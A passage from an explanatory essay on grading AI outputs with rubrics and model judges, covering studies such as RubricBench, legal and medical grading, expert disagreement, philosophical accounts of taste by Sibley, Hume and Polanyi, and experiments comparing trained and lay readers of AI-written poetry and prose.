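| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The choice of judge made almost no difference in Lin's study of examination answers, where the judges had the official solutions, but on PaperBench it determined whether the grader was poor or useful. Starace and colleagues still considered o3-mini less accurate than an expert, but an expert would have needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's are much better at programming.

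PaperBench also shows that the working principle is cautious, because models with the relevant skill can apply some rubrics that an ordinary person couldn't.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, describes how legal tests have moved to the same design since 2025. There is some direct evidence that an expert's rubric helps a model apply the expert's standard. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four final examinations at American law schools. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a short instruction. In the German study *GradeLegal*, adding both a marking scheme and a sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with the examiner on 16 public-law scripts from 0.58 to 0.91, measured by weighted kappa. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement for unclear reasons,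 so a developer can't take the benefit for granted.

### Who should write the criteria

Weeks of an expert's time is a lot to spend on one task. The Chinese legal test PLawBench took about three expert hours per task, including the rubric. Having a model write the criteria would take far less expert time.

But the judges in *RubricBench* did much worse with their own rubrics than with human ones. The test contains 1,147 hard pairs of answers for which people's preferences had already been recorded. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no items for each question without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and kept only what they agreed on, usually four to six items. The researchers measured how often a judge picked the answer people preferred when it had no rubric, its own rubric, or the human one.

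| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, the human rubrics were better than the judges' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose pairs of answers to mislead judges. In some pairs, for example, the worse answer was much longer or sounded more professional. As a result, some judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

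The human-written rubrics often drew more on a sense of what the question needed than on specialist knowledge. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric required asking for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a reply that assumed a rate of 3%. On safety questions, the human rubrics included items that required a refusal, and Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 91% of the time with those rubrics but 25% of the time with its own.

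The models wrote enough items, but 54% to 76% of them, depending on which of five methods generated the rubric, matched no human item. The five methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with just two of the human items, compared with 58% with its own whole rubric.

Even with the human rubrics, the judges were wrong at least about 15% of the time. Some of these cases were probably close calls between two decent answers, but others were plain errors in applying the rubric. One judge noted that an answer failed a required item, then preferred it anyway because it explained the problem better. Asking judges only for a verdict on each item, and having a program compute the total, would prevent that.

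A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rubrics in several ways and then choose the better answer in each of many pairs. One test, JudgeBench, had 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The other, PPE, had 10,200 pairs that users of a public chatbot site had compared.

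| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| The same, refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to generic criteria, which distract the judge. For example, a model that has seen only a mathematics question might write the criterion "explains each step clearly", which a wrong answer can meet as well as a right one.

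The method starts from eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet cannot separate them. The method discards duplicates and any criteria on which a weak model's answers score higher than a strong model's. It also gives less weight to criteria whose results tend to agree, so that one quality doesn't count several times.

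The sample answers may have helped in a second way. Half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and on questions with a right answer, the solution could have reached the judge through the rubric. That would still be useful in practice, but part of the gain would then come from a better-informed rubric author.

Model-written criteria may still be useful, but these results suggest that a model should be given some real attempts at the task before it writes any, and that a person who understands the task should correct the draft. According to Nagl, nobody yet knows whether an expert's review can make a model's draft as good as an expert's own rubric at an acceptable cost.

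### Where applying the rubric still takes an expert

A fixed list of accepted answers can leave out sound ones that nobody foresaw. Law examiners meet this problem constantly, because many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. German courts have ruled that an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A grader who accepts only the answers on a list can easily break that rule.

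Nagl gives an example in which the answer to question A, worth four points, decides whether question B, worth six, arises at all. The model solution answers A with yes and goes on to B. A candidate who makes a good case for no has nothing to write about B and can earn at most four of the ten points. Dropping B from the total is no better, since the candidate then gets full marks for less than half the work. An examiner has to decide what would be a fair equivalent, and a lay grader or a model working from the list of points has no basis for that decision.

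Careful wording removes part of the problem. "Concludes that the contract is void" rewards only one result, while "discusses whether the seller's mistake makes the contract void, and gives a legal reason" rewards a reasoned argument for either conclusion. The rubric can also include an instruction to pass unexpected solutions to an expert, but this works only if the judge recognises them. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers with planted alternative solutions. In BenGER, a German test in which the judge compares each answer with a reference solution, other routes to a result were one of the main causes of disagreement between the judge and human graders.

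A rubric can miss fundamental errors that none of its items name. The clearest example comes from Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested language models on the Chamber's entrance examination under the same conditions as human candidates. In the practical part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a case, for up to 100 points.

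The official examiners failed three model-written judgments for fundamental errors and gave them between 8 and 37 points. A model judge with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points. The models' weaknesses included citing the wrong legal provisions and arguing poorly. A judgment can cover nearly every point on a list and still be worthless, just as the reply that recommended honey covered every point about the fever.

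Three judgments is a small sample, and later models may well be better at judging Polish procurement law. But part of the problem comes from adding up points. If each item is worth a few points, an answer loses only a few points for an error that would overturn the whole judgment. A rubric can cap the grade or fail the answer for fatal errors, but its author has to foresee them, and Nagl reports that examiners disagree about which errors should be fatal. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

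To apply even a yes-or-no item such as "contains no false statements about diabetes", the grader must know about diabetes. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested what happens when a judge has to supply such knowledge itself. They gave ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists 25 questions from their own field. For each question, the experts chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4, acting as a model judge, chose between the same pairs of answers without a list of what a good answer should contain.

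| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Between experts and the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Between experts and the judge, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

A coin toss would agree about half the time, so the judge beat chance by roughly half as much as the experts did. The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called a reply harmful for "taking a couple nonspecific symptoms and telling someone what they likely have". A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. The judge often missed such problems and commented instead on how closely a reply followed the instructions. It also tended to treat more detailed replies as clearer, while one psychologist preferred a short reply because a long one might alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

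Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 judged like a lay person because developers had trained such models largely on lay people's preferences. When ten lay people per field compared the same answers, they did agree more with the ordinary judge than with the one acting as an expert.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones know much more about nutrition and mental health, so the size of this gap is a poor guide to how a judge would perform today. The underlying limit is more durable, though. Nagl cites Krumdick and colleagues' finding that, without a reference answer, model judges agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. As models learn more, they will be able to judge more claims, but people most want to test new models on the hardest questions in a field, which judges are least likely to be able to answer.

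Once the psychologist has raised the objection, it could become the checkable criterion "does not tell the user which disorder they probably have". An expert who reads a few dozen real answers will collect many such objections, and each can go into the next version of the rubric, but the expert is still needed to spot errors the rubric doesn't yet cover.

### When the experts disagree

Experts often give the same work different grades, as in the law examination figures collected by Nagl. In 1968 Klein and Hart had 17 American law professors grade the same essays without a marking guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation in grades comes from differences between the essays. Hufeld (2024) had 15 or 16 graders mark each of 15 scripts from a German practice examination, using the model solution but no points scheme. The highest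 and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on Germany's 18-point scale.

If disagreements are random, averaging several graders reduces them. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders, where r is the reliability of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.58 between individual professors' grades, the average of three professors' grades would have a reliability of 0.81, and the average of all 17 would have a reliability of 0.96, which is what Klein and Hart found. The average of many experts' grades is therefore a much steadier target for a rubric than any one expert's grades.

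A points scheme also helps graders agree. In a study by Strecker and colleagues of a German public-law examination, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. But practising lawyers who used rubrics in JudgmentBench agreed only moderately, and they ranked the answers much better by comparing them in pairs.

Physicians applying HealthBench's consensus criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' general strictness or leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to particular cases, where a physician read a criterion differently from a colleague judging the same reply. Choosing better physicians would therefore change little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians,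 disagreement fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Some of the disagreement came from the questions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A developer can therefore remove some disagreement by adding the missing facts to the question, but the effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

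Much of the rest may be inconsistency. No physician graded the same case twice, so the HealthBench data can't separate a real difference of opinion from a slip. Experts do contradict themselves. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

In Legal Research Bench, model judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at only 0.64. The models had a steadier target, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so their higher kappa doesn't show that they were better than the attorneys. A fair test would compare each attorney with the majority of the others.

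Model judges may also take one side of a dispute among experts without anyone noticing. In a study of Thai bar examinations, three examiners disagreed about how to grade answers on a point that the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's grading, although it was defensible. A developer who saw only the models' scores would see near-unanimity and no sign that the examiners had disagreed.

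Someone therefore has to decide whose standard the rubric will record. The simplest choice is one responsible person. German law lets each examiner set their own standards for a task, as long as they apply them equally to every exam paper. The owner of the kettle shop can do the same, because the emails represent their business. But one physician's preferences would be a poor basis for grading medical advice.

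Another choice is to keep only the criteria that several experts agree on, as *RubricBench* did. This makes the rubric easier to defend but leaves gaps. Suppose two physicians agree that the feverish baby must see a doctor tonight but disagree about giving paracetamol first. If they drop the item on paracetamol, a reply can recommend any dose without losing a point. They could instead keep an item that both accept, such as "does not give a dose of paracetamol without telling the parent to check with a doctor".

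Rubric writers can sometimes take criteria from a profession's published standards. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics based on statutes or financial guidelines, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite a proposal to base medical tests on clinical guidelines instead of individual physicians' opinions. Anyone can look up the authority behind such criteria, but guidelines don't cover every patient, and someone still has to decide which one applies.

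When several verdicts are defensible, the developer can record them all and count a judge as correct if it gives any of them. Forcing experts to agree on a single label can lead the developer to choose a poor judge. Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with a method that allowed more than one reasonable answer.

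## Why taste is hard to write down as criteria

A psychologist who objects to a chatbot's diagnosis can usually turn the objection into a criterion for the next version of the rubric. An editor who prefers one piece of writing to another often can't. Suppose two people each write to a colleague whose father has died:

> I was so sorry to hear about your father. I still think of him teaching me to sharpen a chisel, and then sharpening it again himself when he thought I wasn't looking.

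> I was so sorry to hear about your father. I still think of him teaching me to sharpen a chisel, and of how patient and generous he always was with his time.

Both notes express sympathy, recall a particular occasion and stop after two sentences. An editor would probably prefer the one about the re-sharpened chisel, and might explain that it lets the reader see the man, while the other only praises him. The criterion "shows character through an action instead of naming a virtue" would fit that preference, but it could mislead if the father had been gruff with nearly everyone, because then "he was always patient with me" might be the most moving thing anyone could write.

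### Features that are never enough

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a novel has many characters or takes place in a manufacturing town. It takes taste to notice that a poem is tightly knit or that a character never comes to life. Remarks of the first kind correspond closely to checkable criteria.

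Sibley accepts that qualities such as grace depend on ordinary features. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and the curve of its side. But he argues that no set of ordinary features guarantees that something is delicate, graceful or moving. For other kinds of words, ordinary features can be enough. Four equal sides and four right angles make a figure square. "Intelligent" has no fixed definition, but nobody can deny that a person is intelligent if they show enough of the signs, such as mastering facts quickly, following complicated instructions and solving hard problems. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud cancels it. But someone can hear every line of a vase described and still wonder whether it is graceful.

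Sibley's main evidence is that the same features can produce opposite qualities. Pale colours, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid ones. Regular metre and rhyme can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous. He doesn't think a richer vocabulary would help, because the quality depends on the exact combination of features, and a slight change can spoil it. If he is right, an item such as "uses a regular metre" can't have one fixed weight in a rubric for all poems.

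Sibley's argument has limits, some of which he points out himself. Features can rule a quality out; a painting entirely in pale pastels, for example, cannot be garish. A rule also seems to work in some marginal cases, such as "the thinner the glass, the more delicate it is". And Sibley sets aside what makes a work good, so his argument applies directly to "moving" and "graceful" but not to "excellent". A rubric could still list "is moving" and "is tightly organised" as items and add them up, though applying them would take a grader with taste.

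Sibley also imagines a man without taste who works out rules by careful observation. He would often say the right thing, but he would be guessing, and a small change in an object could make his rules fail. Sibley concludes that the man has no idea what delicacy is. For someone who only needs grades, it matters more that he would often be right. Sibley argues from the way people use words and doesn't measure how often that would be. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a reply to his work, questions whether the line between the two groups of remarks is sharp, but accepts that aesthetic qualities can't be defined in terms of ordinary features.

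### The verdict of practised judges

David Hume observes in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that everyone praises "elegance" and "simplicity" in writing and condemns "affectation", but critics disagree about which works these words describe. Similarly, graders could all approve a rubric that contains "elegant prose" and then give the same story very different scores.

For Hume, the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of good judges, who have sound sense and fine perception, have practised judging many works, have compared good works with bad, and are free from prejudice. He thinks judges need practice because a first reading is hurried and confused, and because a florid style can please at first but soon become tiresome. They need comparison because even a crude painting has some merit, and a person who has seen nothing better will admire it. Both are reasons to distrust a grader who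 reads each piece once and knows few others of its kind.

Hume still finds rules useful. He regards them as generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and he explains their value with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The men's palates were just as good before anyone found the key, but the key proved them right. Similarly, critics can use a rule to defend a judgement they have already reached by reading.

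Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, notes that scholars still disagree about what Hume's standard is, since he appeals to good judges but also hints at rules and at the test of time. The test of time can't be applied to a story a model has just written, and good judges are hard to find. If we choose people who admire the best works, we must already know which works are best. Hume answers that whether someone is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can investigate. A developer could check a grader's reading experience and look for conflicts of interest. Fine perception is harder to check, but the developer could make a good passage slightly worse and see whether the grader notices.

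Hume's account also requires good judges to agree, at least roughly. Diederich and colleagues studied 53 readers, including English teachers and editors, who hardly agreed. Hume could reply that true judges are rare and that few of these readers qualified. If so, a developer will struggle to hire enough true judges.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's best-known statement about tacit knowledge, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". His paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills, such as a cyclist's ability to balance without being able to explain how. Most people can also recognise a friend at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. British police at the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture was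 only one clue among several.

According to Polanyi, people rely on the parts of a thing while they attend to the whole, and they can lose the whole when they turn to the parts. If you repeat "table" twenty times and listen to the sound, the word's meaning fades. A reader who scores a story's rhythm, imagery and structure separately may likewise lose the effect they produce together. Polanyi adds that taking something apart deepens understanding if you put it back together afterwards, so the reader might score the parts and then reread the story before grading it.

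In one experiment he describes, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people learned to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. An editor interviewed for a rubric might also sincerely give the wrong reason for preferring one of the condolence notes. Judging prose is far more complicated than anticipating a shock, so the experiment doesn't show that editors make this mistake, but the possibility is a good reason to test an editor's proposed criterion against the editor's own choices between new pieces.

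Polanyi's argument is a weaker objection to rubrics than his famous sentence suggests. He accepts that researchers can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. People in the shock experiments could easily spot the relevant syllables once they learned which ones they were. So something an expert cannot put into words now may later become a criterion. Polanyi thinks such analyses are always incomplete, since nobody learns to swim from a list of movements, but an incomplete list may be enough for grading.

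How much the editor can tell also depends heavily on what counts as telling. *Tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on Polanyi's idea, says this is hard to define. If telling includes showing a pupil twenty good notes and twenty poor ones, the editor can tell a great deal. Polanyi replies that pupils must still work out for themselves what the examples have in common.

### When the total and the impression disagree

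Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, examines classroom grading of essays, designs, performances and other work that has no single best answer. He argues that even if graders never made mistakes, adding up scores on fixed criteria would give many of these works a different grade than judging each one as a whole, because the criteria often miss what is special about a particular work. He excludes tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means. For example, if a procedure only has to be correct, fast and robust, a grader only needs to measure those three things.

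Hendricks (2013), in *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, summarises a chapter in which Sadler describes how a teacher can finish an essay convinced that it is excellent, yet find that the rubric gives it a mediocre total. Sometimes the teacher realises that a criterion is missing, but adding it now would be unfair because the students wrote their essays expecting only the published criteria to count. Some teachers therefore trust their impression and adjust the item scores until the total matches it. Hendricks, who teaches philosophy, admits to doing this.

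The adjusted scores are misleading. If a teacher raises an essay's mark for structure to reward a brilliant central idea that no item covers, the student will think the structure was better than it was. A developer who compares a model judge with this teacher may conclude that the model is too harsh on structure, when the model applied the item as written and the teacher did not.

Developers can add a missing criterion more easily than teachers can, because they haven't promised students to grade by a fixed list and can regrade every output with the longer one. But the next unusual output may need another criterion.

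Sadler assumes that each work has a "true" appraisal, but concedes that this leaves open what that appraisal could be. When a teacher's impression and the rubric disagree, the impression may be wrong, since a confident style can hide a weak argument. Hendricks uses a rubric partly to avoid overlooking something. JudgmentBench offers some evidence for Sadler's view, because lawyers ranked answers better by comparing pairs than by using a rubric. Chen and colleagues report rank correlations with answer quality of 0.908 for pairs and 0.150 for the rubric. But comparing two answers also differs from giving one answer an overall grade, so dropping the criteria doesn't explain the whole gap.

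### A theorem about fixed lists

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, give a mathematical argument against using one fixed rubric for everything. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the criteria, each of which assigns a number to any pair of a prompt and an output. Let R be the true quality of the output. The theorem is that for any finite list of criteria there is some R, which varies from output to output, such that

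Corr(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β) = 0

for every choice of the weights α₁, …, αₙ and the constant β. Even the best weighted sum then predicts R no better than guessing the average every time.

The proof represents each criterion as a vector in a space where two vectors are at right angles if the quantities they represent are uncorrelated. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If there are at least two more possible outputs than criteria, as there always are for writing, the space has more than n dimensions. It therefore contains a vector, R, at right angles to every criterion and every weighted sum of them.

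Suppose that the four kinds of poem below, judged on two criteria, are equally common. Suppose also that a poem works if it follows a traditional form completely or not at all, but sounds like a mistake if it follows only half of it.

| Rhymes | Regular metre | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Yes | No | −1 |
| No | Yes | −1 |
| No | No | +1 |

Suppose that poems have an average quality of 0 whether or not they rhyme, and whether or not they have a regular metre, but that the rule "both rhyme and metre, or neither" predicts quality perfectly. No weighted sum of the two verdicts would help predict quality. The verdicts contain all the information the grader needs, so the failure comes from adding them up.

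A better formula for combining the verdicts is not always enough. Ten yes-or-no criteria can produce only 1,024 patterns of verdicts, so many outputs share the same pattern. If two of those outputs differ in quality, no formula based on the verdicts can show which is better. The two condolence notes, for example, differ in quality but get the same verdicts, because both express sympathy, recall an occasion and stop after two sentences.

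The theorem is much weaker than it may sound. It allows us to choose R after seeing the list, specifically to make the list fail, and this R need not be anything a reader cares about. The theorem also doesn't show that there is some kind of quality no list can capture. For any R, a list with the single criterion "R" would be perfect, though perhaps nobody could apply it. Gupta and colleagues present the result as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and say that it doesn't refute their use in practice. Chen and colleagues go further, writing that as tasks become more varied, the chance that a fixed rubric still fits approaches zero. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it doesn't address how likely any particular R is.

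It also leaves open what happens if someone writes new criteria for each task. CARMO has a language model write criteria for every question before grading the answers. That is sensible, since criteria that suit refund emails will not suit sonnets. But the claim that new criteria avoid the problem is only an informal conjecture in the paper. The theorem applies within a single task too, because there are countless possible notes to the same grieving colleague. New criteria help only if their author chooses ones that track the quality in question.

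CARMO's gains were uneven. Gupta and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers to difficult chat questions. With CARMO instead of an ordinary judging prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 85.7% and GPT-4o's from 80.4% to 82.4%, but GPT-4's fell from 79.9% to 78.0%.

### Three things called taste

People use "taste" to mean unstated knowledge, trained sensitivity or preference, and the right grader depends on which one is involved.

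Some taste is knowledge that nobody has put into words yet. For example, a magazine editor may keep rejecting stories without being able to say why. An assistant who compares them with the accepted stories may then notice that the rejected ones all explain their endings. The assistant can write this down as a criterion that a lay grader or a model can apply.

Some criteria take trained sensitivity to apply, and writing them down doesn't pass that sensitivity on. Someone who has read thousands of stories may notice at once that a line of dialogue strikes a false note. "Contains no false notes" is a reasonable criterion, but it is of little use to a grader without that experience, because a rubric can only direct sensitivity the grader already has.

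Tests of whether a model has this sensitivity should use new work, because the model may know the reputation of anything famous. *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, written by a literary critic when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was new, describes trying a version of ChatGPT that someone had given criteria for judging poetry. It gave a poem by Emily Dickinson 95 out of 100, one by A. E. Housman 89, and one by William McGonagall, who is famous for bad verse, 61. The critic thought this largely right. But the model scored an AI-written imitation of *Paradise Lost* as highly as the Dickinson, although the critic found the imitation generic. The critic suspects that the model had learned how good the known poems were and couldn't judge the new one, but also considers that AI may be developing its own taste. This was one person's trial of a few poems with models that are now old.

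No one is an expert in matters of pure preference. Hume says that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that there is no standard for ranking these preferences. The grader should therefore belong to the intended audience, or at least know what that audience likes. If half of the readers want long, ornate sentences and half want short, plain ones, an average score hides the split, and it would be better to report each group's scores separately. When one person is entitled to choose, as at the kettle shop, that person's preference is easy to turn into a checkable criterion, such as a ban on exclamation marks.

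When two readers disagree, it can be hard to tell whether one has missed something or they just like different things. Sibley describes how critics point to details, make comparisons, try one metaphor after another and repeat themselves until the other person sees what they see. To find out why they disagree, two readers could do this for each other and then write down their final verdicts in private, so that neither gives in out of politeness. A reader who changes their mind had probably missed something, but if both have noticed the same things and still disagree, they more likely have different preferences.

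### Learning from examples and partial criteria

Taste can still be taught. Sibley points out that children learn words like "graceful" from examples, helped by the same gestures and comparisons that critics use. Polanyi says that medical students learn to apply their lists of symptoms only by practising at the bedside. Sadler wants students to read many pieces of very different quality, judge each as a whole and only then look for reasons. A model can also learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Sibley might object that such a model would only be guessing, like his man without taste. If so, a slight change to a piece might mislead it, and an editor can test this by making such changes to pieces the model has judged correctly.

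Partial criteria are useful too, because it is often easier to say what ruins a piece of writing than what makes it excellent. Getting the father's name wrong spoils almost any condolence note, though accuracy alone doesn't make a note moving. Sadler accepts that some criteria, such as grammar and logical development, may always be relevant to essays. Chen and colleagues conclude that rubrics are better for separating poor outputs from acceptable ones than good outputs from excellent ones.

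Even these criteria have exceptions. A story in dialect may break the rules of school grammar on every line, and Hendricks wonders whether a top essay could do without a clear thesis statement. Rejecting an unusual email by mistake matters little to a shop that sends ten thousand refund emails, but a mistaken rejection matters more to a magazine looking for the best of five hundred stories. The magazine can use a rubric to remove the plainly incompetent stories, but an editor should look at any that fail in an interesting way.

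## Judging whether a piece of writing is excellent

Edwin Chen, the founder of the data company Surge AI, explains the difficulty with an eight-line poem about the moon. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, a December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he says that a developer who hasn't thought about quality will check whether the output is a poem, whether it has eight lines and whether it contains the word "moon". A poem that begins like this could pass all three checks:

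> The moon is round, the moon is white,
> It shines above us every night.

Edwin Chen cares less about whether a poem about moonlight has eight lines than about whether it is unique, has subtle imagery, and surprises readers or teaches them something about its subject. He says there are a thousand ways to write such a poem, and one of his examples, a haiku about moonlight on water, would fail a check for eight lines.

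Surge AI sells expert data, so its founder gains when developers believe that checklists and lay graders are not good enough. The couplet shows the checklist's weakness, so readers don't have to take his word for it. It is harder to establish whether experts are better than other people at judging the qualities a checklist misses. Researchers have tested this by giving poems, stories and essays to experts, lay readers and models.

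### A dull story with full marks

A longer checklist helps less than one might expect. A lay reader could check all ten items of this rubric for a short story:

1. The main character has a name.
2. The reader learns what the main character wants.
3. Something stands in the way.
4. The main character makes a decision that affects the outcome.
5. At least one detail appeals to a sense other than sight.
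6. At least two characters speak.
7. The order of events is clear.
8. By the end, the main character's situation or outlook has changed.
9. The ending returns to something from the opening.
10. There are no mistakes in spelling or grammar.

Here is a story that meets all of them:

> Maria stood in the kitchen, which smelled of coffee, and looked at her grandmother's old clock. It had stopped. She wanted it to work again before her grandmother came to visit on Sunday.
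>
> She took it to the repair shop, but the owner shook his head. "Nobody makes these parts any more," he said.
>
> "Then I'll mend it myself," said Maria.
>
> She worked on the clock every evening. It was difficult, and several times she almost gave up. Late on Saturday she moved one last wheel, and the clock began to tick.
>
> On Sunday her grandmother heard it and smiled. "You were always patient," she said. Maria realised that even broken things can be mended with time and care. In the kitchen, which smelled of coffee, the clock ticked on.

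An editor would probably reject the story. Readers learn that the repair was difficult but not why, nothing distinguishes the grandmother from any other, and the ending explains a lesson that most people will have guessed by the second paragraph. Each complaint could become a new rubric item. But if the rubric also required the writer to show how the main character solves the problem and to leave the lesson unstated, the writer could mention a bent wheel, cut the sentence about broken things, and score twelve out of twelve with a story that is hardly better.

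The new items can also lower the scores of better work. In Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, which ranks models by having professional writers compare their outputs, one task was to write a quiet story about a man who helps an elderly neighbour look for a cat that may not exist. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's version and praised the slow growth of the friendship. But the man wants nothing in particular beyond his coffee and crossword, and near the end he reflects that some things "were not meant to be found". A strict grader would take off one point for the missing goal and another for the stated lesson, leaving the story with a lower score than the one about Maria's clock.

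A rubric item such as "holds the reader's interest" might rank the two stories correctly. But readers would have to judge this by their own reactions, and trained and lay readers often react differently.

### What trained and lay readers prefer

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, report the best-known experiment with lay readers. Participants read a mixture of poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT, and did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which.

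In a second experiment, which Nature Asia summarises, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that a person had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told a third nothing. The third group preferred the AI's poems. The group told that an AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than the group told that a person had, regardless of who had written them. Any comparison of human and machine writing therefore has to hide the source from the raters.

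The model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Dean, in *Poetry by History's Greatest Poets or AI?*, quotes its imitation of Sylvia Plath, which begins "The air is thick with tension, / My mind is a tangled mess". The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts liked the AI's poems because they were simpler, and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence.

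Their participants were all non-experts, so the experiment could not show what experts would have preferred. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained and lay readers to judge the same texts. Graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, without the writers' names, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. In total, 28 of the graduates, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel made 10,920 judgements.

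In another part of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| As better written, ordinary models | 27% | 57% |
| As better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| As closer to the author's style, ordinary models | 29% | 51% |
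| As closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. They divide the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that readers choose the human one. Since each choice is between two passages, this gives the square of the ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

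Here p is the share of comparisons that the AI passage wins. The formula reproduces the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned model, and the table uses it to estimate the others. The paper's odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of ordinary models' writing therefore means that trained readers preferred the human passages by nearly three to one, though the paper describes this as an eight-fold preference.

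Even so, lay readers mostly preferred the passages by ordinary models, while trained readers mostly preferred those by trained writers. A developer who asked only lay readers which passages were better written would have concluded that the models wrote better.

The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did. On the quality of ordinary models' writing, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the lay readers, which is hardly better than chance. If kappa is close to the correlation between two readers, the formula for averaging graders implies that a reliability of 0.8 would require about six trained readers or nearly fifty lay readers. Even with fifty, the average would reliably measure only what lay readers like.

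After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages. The trained readers also agreed more with each other about quality (their kappa rose to 0.67), so confusion alone doesn't explain their preference. But the passages were too short to test a plot, and the task was imitation, where a model trained on all of an author's books may have an advantage it wouldn't have in original work.

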